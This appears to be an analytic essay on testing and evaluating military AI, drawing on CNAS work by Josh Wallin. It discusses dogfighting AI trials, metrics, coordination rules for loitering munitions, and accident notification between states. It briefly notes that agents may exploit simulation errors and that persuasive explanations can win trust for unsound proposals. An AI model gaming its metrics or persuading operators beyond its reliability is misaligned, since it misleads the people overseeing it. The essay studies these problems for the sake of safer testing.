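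Wallin also asks developers to emphasise explainability early. He accepts that novel tactics may improve performance, but warns that they can prevent adoption if developers do not weigh them against the concerns of testers and operators. Aerospace America reported in 2024 that Hefron compared flying with the AI to flying with a student pilot, since "you don't always know what's going through the student's mind". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an instructor can ask the student to explain their decisions after landing.

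Wallin also wants programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in use. A contest that counts only kills rewards an agent for a head-on gun attack even if the agent nearly collides with its target. Shield AI's broader standards for live flight required a kill rate above 90 per cent when the agent started on the offensive and a loss rate below 10 per cent when it started on the defensive. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew, and a test had to stop if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of another.

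Wallin's fourth remedy is a common set of validated simulation tools, including shared models of the environment and enemy threats, so that each contractor does not have to build its own. In AlphaDogfight, a shared simulation let DARPA compare eight agents under identical conditions. But an error in a shared simulation can affect every contractor. If the simulation omits the strength of the airframe, every contractor may train an agent that overloads the aircraft, and all of them will pass. Validation is therefore essential, and it requires flights. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, engineers in Have Remy reproduced in simulation what the AI had done in the air, and could then develop and test a correction within hours.

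Finally, Wallin would adapt test safety rules to systems without a crew. The X-62A carries people, so its safety trips stop an agent before it reaches a dangerous state, and testers never see what the agent would have done next. With an uncrewed aircraft over an empty range, they could let the agent continue and learn from any crash. Wallin doesn't suggest that such tests are free of risk. A large drone is expensive, and it can still hit another aircraft or someone on the ground.

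### Comfort and persuasion

Developers who remove whatever makes pilots uneasy may also remove the tactics that made the AI worth having. Banger lost to an agent that did not fight like an F-16 pilot. The ACE results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the constraints that developers added for live flight made the agents win less often.

The weight a pilot's objection deserves depends on the reason for it. A manoeuvre that lifts the crew out of their seats is a nuisance in the X-62A but irrelevant in a drone, while one that risks a collision is dangerous in both. A manoeuvre that nobody can predict is a problem for any drone that has to fly beside crewed jets. An objection may also be a sign that the agent is exploiting an error in the simulation. Wallin says novel tactics should be "balanced against" operators' concerns, which leaves room to keep a strange tactic that works.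 But unless someone records the reason for each objection and tests the tactic, the balance will favour the tactics pilots already use.

Explanations carry a different risk, because they can raise trust without making the system more reliable. Suppose an agent proposes 100 manoeuvres, of which 80 are sound. The table uses invented figures to compare a pilot's choices in three cases: with no explanation, with one that makes every proposal sound convincing, and with one that helps the pilot tell good proposals from bad.

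| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound manoeuvres accepted | 48 | 72 | 76 |
| Unsound manoeuvres accepted | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Total accepted | 60 | 90 | 80 |

If testers measured trust by how many proposals the pilot accepts, they would choose the persuasive explanation, even though it leads the pilot to accept 18 unsound manoeuvres instead of 4. Because the agent is usually right, the persuasive explanation still increases the number of correct decisions from 56 to 74. That trade-off may be good when a mistake wastes fuel and terrible when it causes a collision. Testers can detect the increase in unsound manoeuvres by including proposals they know to be faulty and counting how many the pilots reject. Explainability supports Wallin's case for assurance only if it passes such a test.

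### Whether early testing saves time

Wallin told the launch audience that he worried about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process", and he expects early testing to save time as well as money. The X-62A flights partly support him. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that the ACE team sometimes changed flight control software within a day. The team could do this because the safety trips did not depend on the AI. But the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said that an aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification, so quick experiments alone do not produce a weapon that a squadron may fly.

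GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the December report behind the 13 recommendations, gives Wallin broader support. The Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO says testing often only reveals that plans were unrealistic from the start, though programmes often blame delays on the problems found in testing. Air Force Test Center officials said testers had historically withheld findings from programmes until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs.

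Pentagon policies for software and urgent purchases contained parts of the practices GAO recommends, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO found no evidence that the programmes it reviewed had put the practices into effect. The department agreed with seven of GAO's recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the order. Streamlining could remove the delays GAO criticises, but less oversight would not bring testers into a programme earlier.

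### Testing in the middle of a war

Shanahan, who spoke beside Wallin at the launch, said testing should continue after fielding, with some of it done at the front. He said that AI without regular updates will "go stale", and that an adversary will corrupt it until it is worse than having no AI. He argued that not every update can go back to a central test facility during intense fighting. As an idea to think through, he suggested that units might have their own qualified AI testers, with a special patch like that of a Top Gun graduate.

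A tester in the unit would know the local weather and the enemy's latest tactics, and could check an update against both. But they would have few targets, little time and a commander pressing for the update. Since 299 trials without a failure are needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, a unit could rarely establish on its own that an update is safe. It could more realistically confirm that a centrally tested update still works in local conditions, and return to the previous version if it does not. Schmidt and Guertin likewise propose that front-line units test incremental updates in a "controlled and reversible way".

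### The price of waiting

Delay also carries risks. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said after a flight in the X-62A, "It's a security risk not to have it" (Fortune, 2024). Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, a test squadron commander, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that skipping testing passes all the risk to the troops, while testing endlessly means they never receive the weapon. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) wants the Pentagon to accept more operational risk, because it may be too late to adapt once a major war begins. He would modernise testing rather than eliminate it, since he expects trust to determine how widely the military uses AI.

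Whether a navy should test an upgrade before installing it depends partly on how long the test takes. Suppose a ship's old Phalanx stops 80 per cent of missiles. A new version stops 90 per cent if it is sound and 60 per cent if it has a hidden flaw, and the chance of a flaw is one in five. In a year-long war, a navy that installs the new version at once can expect to stop 84 per cent. If it first runs a test that always finds the flaw, it uses the old gun during the test and the better of the two afterwards. With a one-month test, it can expect to stop about 87 per cent over the year. With a six-month test, the figure is 84 again, and anything longer is worse than no test. If the chance of a flaw were above one in three, installing the new version untested would be worse than keeping the old one. Under these assumptions, people who want speed and people who want evidence both have reason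 to support a faster test.

Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that the Pentagon will spend the time saved on safety. They argue that AI companies and their allies invoke a race with China to justify levels of risk that the military would not accept from other technology. They cite Chauncey Starr as a counterexample, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during an actual arms race. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide through its democratic institutions whether to accept it.

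Wallin's eight recommendations would help the Pentagon learn sooner how often a system fails, but none sets a limit on how many failures are acceptable. Someone must still set that limit, and officials in a hurry could use good evidence to approve a bad system. Shanahan shares part of this concern. He called it "risky" to rush systems into the field for fear of losing to China, because the military would discover in battle that they do not work as intended.

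The Pentagon's four 2025 contracts for commercial AI models are a concrete example of the dispute. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, in remarks the AI Now Institute republished, that proper testing normally takes much longer than the awards had allowed, and that the models would probably not meet defence standards for critical uses. She accepted that experiments and research projects might not need the full process. Wallin's two CNAS reports came out before the awards, but his advice to match the testing to the use applies to them. Under that advice, the military would have to retest a model if it moved it from drafting routine paperwork to choosing targets, even if the supplier had not changed the code.

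## Accidents between autonomous systems and between states

Two weapons that have each passed their own tests can still cause an accident when they interact. Wallin makes this case in CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) with a fictional scenario set in 2035.

### Two munitions and one vehicle

A surveillance drone flying at 5,000 metres over eastern Europe spots what looks like a tank among trees. A nearby commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that fly to an area, look for a target and crash into it. They come from different manufacturers because nothing else is available. As they approach, one classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with high certainty as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming stops the munitions from contacting a human, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

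Wallin considers several ways to settle the disagreement. The munitions could give most weight to the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors. They could call off the strike if any system indicates that the target may not be hostile. Or each could follow its own logic. He doesn't choose between them, but he argues that a group of autonomous systems creates risks that none of its members has alone. He applies this argument to all autonomous systems, whether or not they use AI.

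Requiring two munitions to agree before a strike means they attack fewer friendly vehicles but miss more hostile ones, as some invented figures show. Suppose each munition misidentifies 5 per cent of vehicles, friendly or hostile, and the errors are independent. The munitions disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 9.5 per cent of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If either can trigger a strike, they will attack 9.75 per cent of friendly vehicles (1 − 0.95²) and miss 0.25 per cent of hostile ones (0.05²). If both must agree, they will attack 0.25 per cent of friendly vehicles and miss 9.75 per cent of hostile ones.

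Using the surveillance drone to break ties has the same effect as letting either munition trigger the strike, because the drone has already reported a tank. Calling off the strike at any doubt requires both munitions to agree. If each munition acts on its own identification, at least one will hit a friendly vehicle 9.75 per cent of the time, and both will hit a real tank only 90.25 per cent of the time. This is a poor result for Wallin's commander, who needs both to strike to disable the tank.

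The better rule depends partly on how many friendly vehicles are in the area. If 50 of every 1,000 suspected tanks are friendly, requiring agreement saves about five friendly vehicles but lets about 90 more tanks escape. A commander could reasonably prefer either outcome. But each manufacturer can prove that its munition meets a 5 per cent error limit even if no one has chosen between those outcomes.

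Friendly fire by automated weapons has already happened. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* describes two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system. In one, the system shot down a British aircraft. People flew the aircraft, so this was not an accident between two autonomous systems. Wallin's scenario remains a forecast, but it involves the same mistake of taking a friend for an enemy.

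### When one decoy fools both

Requiring agreement works well only if the munitions make different mistakes. The table compares three cases in which each munition is still wrong 5 per cent of the time. In the middle column, 2 per cent of vehicles fool both munitions, and the remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions disagree | 9.5% | 5.8% | 0% |
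| Strikes on friendly vehicles, either can trigger | 9.75% | 7.9% | 5% |
| Strikes on friendly vehicles, both must agree | 0.25% | 2.1% | 5% |

A small overlap in errors makes the stricter rule more than eight times as dangerous to friendly vehicles. Testers who measured each munition's accuracy separately would see no difference between the three cases. If they counted only disagreements, they would give the best rating to the pair whose munitions make all their mistakes together.

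An opponent can create such an overlap deliberately. A dummy tank that fools both munitions will draw both, whichever rule they follow. A marking that makes a real tank look friendly to both will protect it as long as the trick works. Buying from two manufacturers may not help much because, as Wallin and Reddie note, attacks can carry over from one AI system to another.

### Standards for behaviour

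Wallin's main remedy is to develop behavioural standards, shared rules for what autonomous systems do when they operate near one another. Existing technical standards mostly cover interfaces, or how machines exchange data. An article in War on the Rocks argues for common communication standards using the example of USB, which lets devices from different manufacturers exchange data and power. Such a standard would let the two munitions exchange the messages "enemy tank" and "friendly carrier", but they would still have no rule for what to do next.

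Human crews learn such rules in training and can improvise when no rule applies. CNAS argues that autonomous systems can't rely on this informal coordination, so developers must program coordination in advance, even between systems from different suppliers. Under the behavioural standard for ships, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on each turn to starboard, so they pass safely even if neither uses a radio. Wallin wants autonomous systems to keep their movements and fire out of one another's way just as automatically.

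Target identification is harder than passing at sea because no action is safe in every case. If jamming also cuts the link between the munitions, they can't detect conflicting identifications, so the standard has to include a rule for what a munition does without contact. If it must hold fire, the enemy can stop the attack with a jammer, but if it may strike alone, the risk to friendly vehicles returns to 9.75 per cent. Loss of contact may also be the usual condition. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

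A behavioural standard therefore can't remove the trade-off between friendly losses and missed enemies. But it requires someone to decide how to balance the two before the battle, and it gives every manufacturer the same decision to build in.

### Testing systems together

Developers can follow a standard and still make mistakes, so Wallin also wants joint testing. Military plans often assume that different systems can operate in the same area. He would have the services put leaders in charge of making sure they can, connect programmes early if their products appear in the same plan, and have testers certify that the systems work together well enough.

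Testing every combination would take a very large number of trials. Ten types of drone form 45 pairs, and 20 types form 190. Showing that a pair has a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing all 190 pairs would take 56,810. An update to one of the 20 types would require retesting 19 pairs, or another 5,681 trials, and testing groups of three or more would add to the total.

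Most of this work would have to be done in simulation, and Wallin recommends common modelling tools alongside live tests. He expects engineers who share tools to move towards compatible designs even if they never speak to one another. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine trillions of scenarios. Testers would use them to choose a few conditions for realistic trials, and would treat any mismatch between trial and simulation as a probable flaw in the simulation. They would begin with single components and work up to teams of autonomous systems. But the department calls integration testing "necessary but not sufficient" for finding every behaviour that emerges when systems interact.

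The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) directs operational testers to evaluate AI models as integrated with the other parts of a single system. It mentions interoperability as one use for simulation, but two munitions from separate programmes could each satisfy the manual without ever flying together.

Separate development is still common. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a CSIS paper on orchestration software, which coordinates many weapons and sensors. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the Maven Smart System as the backbone of its project to connect the services' sensors and weapons, but every service still builds its own software alongside it. CSIS also argues that assurance should cover the software that selects targets and directs force across platforms, as well as the munitions. In the 2035 scenario, that would include any program that weighs the three conflicting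 reports.

### Whether common standards create common weaknesses

An enemy who learns a common rule can plan around it. If both munitions must agree before striking, the enemy can save the tank by fooling just one. If either can trigger a strike, fooling one is enough to cause an attack on a friendly vehicle. An enemy would also gain much more from studying a rule that every American drone follows than from studying one manufacturer's private method.

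But munitions can share a rule for handling disagreements without sharing the software that identifies targets. In the calculation, the two munitions can follow the same rule while their errors remain independent. The danger comes from common training data or models, which can spread one mistake to every supplier, as a flawed shared simulation can. The Pentagon could standardise the munitions' behaviour and still pay for different sensors and separately trained recognisers. It would then have to accept more disagreements, since these are how one munition's mistake is discovered.

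Independent test data is another safeguard. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to keep one set of data that developers never see and that includes unfamiliar examples. Testing on this data could expose a flaw in the data that every developer used, provided the testers did not collect their own in the same way. However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

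Wasser and Wallin argue in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (2025) that coalitions must establish interoperability before a war starts. Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Wallin suggest in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025) that the United States and its allies share AI models, technical standards and test practices. Shared test practices would help allies find errors in their own systems, but a shared model could spread one army's errors to all the others. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin also want the United States to help allies protect their AI against hacking and deception, which becomes more important if the allies use the same models.

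### Accidents that look like attacks

Wallin and Reddie also worry about accidents that cross borders, and they begin with three close calls. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile flew from Sirsa into Pakistan and landed in a thinly populated area. Nobody was hurt, and India called it an accident, but some feared that Pakistan would respond in kind. Later that year a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, and uncertainty about its origin raised fears that NATO was at war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose to disregard the report.

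None of these was a failure of AI. India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. NATO said a Ukrainian air defence missile probably caused the Polish explosion, and the Soviet satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. The cases show how a mistake can bring states closer to war, but not that AI will make such mistakes more frequent. Wallin and Reddie claim only that it might, as militaries use it for targeting and early warning. All three crises ended without escalation, so they are also evidence of restraint.

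The 1983 case is the most worrying for automation. Rodriguez recounts that Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. Developers and testers have no record of a real nuclear attack they could use to train a system to make that judgement or to check its answers.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports a former senior US official's account of an exercise in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. In the exercise, a weapon hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The players responsible had to prove that an algorithm had gone wrong and that they had not intended the attack. Participants quickly recognised that, between rivals as tense as the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". This is one official's account of a role-play, but it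 identifies one way AI could make a crisis worse. A government may be unable to explain its own weapon's behaviour, or to prove its explanation without letting a rival inspect the weapon.

### Reporting an accident

Wallin and Reddie propose that states notify one another when a military AI system malfunctions. They base this on a system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries can exchange urgent notices about nuclear incidents and request help. After a weapon malfunctioned, a state could use a notice to tell other governments that a strike was unintended and warn them that their systems might have the same fault. Private companies would need a role because militaries often adapt commercial AI. Wallin and Reddie do not want to copy the IAEA as a whole, partly because it divides states into haves and have-nots.

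A notice that an incident was an accident is useful only if the recipient believes it. Suppose a government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If a deliberate attacker would also claim an accident, the claim gives the government no reason to change its estimate. The weapon's records could help if investigators can read them. If the records indicate a malfunction after 90 per cent of real malfunctions, and after 10 per cent of deliberate attacks because the attacker has forged them, then records indicating a malfunction would raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 90 per cent.

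Engineers have to build the capacity to keep such records into the weapon before an accident, so testing also has a diplomatic use. Access is the harder problem. The former official told DefenseScoop that neither country would probably let the other lead an investigation into its military. The participants were therefore drafting investigation standards, so that each side could trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

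Notification may also be too slow. CNAS (2024) reports a proposal for standard signals to alert other forces when an operator has lost control of an uncrewed system. But scenario exercises suggested that such confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when a government may have to respond before anyone has examined a log. Notification seems most promising for isolated peacetime accidents, like the BrahMos launch.

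### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Wallin and Reddie also want governments to agree on technical standards for testing. They would work through existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where a joint committee on AI already writes procedures for assessing machine learning and data quality. They see some grounds for optimism in arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange technical data about their nuclear test sites, and some missile notifications continued after Russia suspended the later New START treaty.

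Their proposal assumes that a state can share safety methods without sharing capability. Many AI systems use neural networks with a similar basic structure, so a test developed for a medical device may also work on an intelligence tool. A government could publish the test while keeping the tool's training data and design secret. AI companies have similarly published safety research while guarding how they build their models.

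Wallin considers assurance a requirement for fielding a weapon, and according to his CNAS biography, *Josh Wallin*, his work aims to improve the adoption of AI by increasing safety and trust. If better testing helps the Pentagon field weapons sooner, sharing test methods with China should help its military do the same, even if the methods reveal nothing about how American drones work. The help could be substantial, because CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* finds that Chinese defence experts worry about their own military's weak standards and test practices.

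The premise therefore holds for secrets but not for military power. Sharing can still be worthwhile, since a rival's unreliable weapon may start a war that nobody wants. A better test makes everyone safer if China would field the weapon anyway, but it might lead China to field a weapon that doubts about reliability had been holding back. Outsiders have trouble telling which is true. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* says the United States knows very little about how robust China's military testing is.

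Sharing rules for investigating accidents, or a common format for safety documents, would help a rival build weapons far less than sharing software that finds a recogniser's hidden faults. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin partly reflect this difference in their 2025 article. They would share models with allies, and best practices for assurance with other states generally. With China, they would put human control over nuclear weapons first, while the United States continues to seek superiority in military AI.

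### What experts from rival countries agreed

According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), experts from rival countries agreed on 22 practices for testing and evaluating military AI in a white paper completed in December 2024. The American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked on it for nearly two years. CNAS published a summary, but neither that nor the text of the practices names the participants, so neither is evidence that Wallin took part.

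Many of the practices match Wallin's recommendations. The experts want testing to run from a system's design to its retirement, and they want testers to validate simulations. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), also addresses the problem of the two munitions. It recommends that testers assess new systems and updates in combination with existing ones, especially when a network connects them. On accidents, it proposes that states consider common standards for which incidents to investigate, who may see classified information, and how much to disclose.

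The agreement is strongest on process. The experts say that errors by generative AI in critical systems must stay within "negligible limits", but leave each state to specify them. Numbers may be much harder to agree on. The former official recalled that a Chinese participant in the unofficial US-China talks once suggested a safety level of 75 per cent, perhaps as a joke, and the Americans were appalled. The practices also include a precautionary principle, under which states would respond to uncertainty about new systems with "caution, pause, and review". This principle is in tension with Wallin's aim of fielding weapons quickly.

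The experts did not bind their governments, which have been slower to agree. Spain hosted an international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after five regional consultations that UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) describes. The United States and China declined to join the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. However, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two countries' leaders agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

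Two of Wallin's colleagues, Stokes and Daniel Remler, had urged the leaders to discuss conventional weapons too. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), they ask what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. They acknowledge China's poor record of keeping commitments, such as a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but think talks could at least help each side tell an accident from an intended attack.
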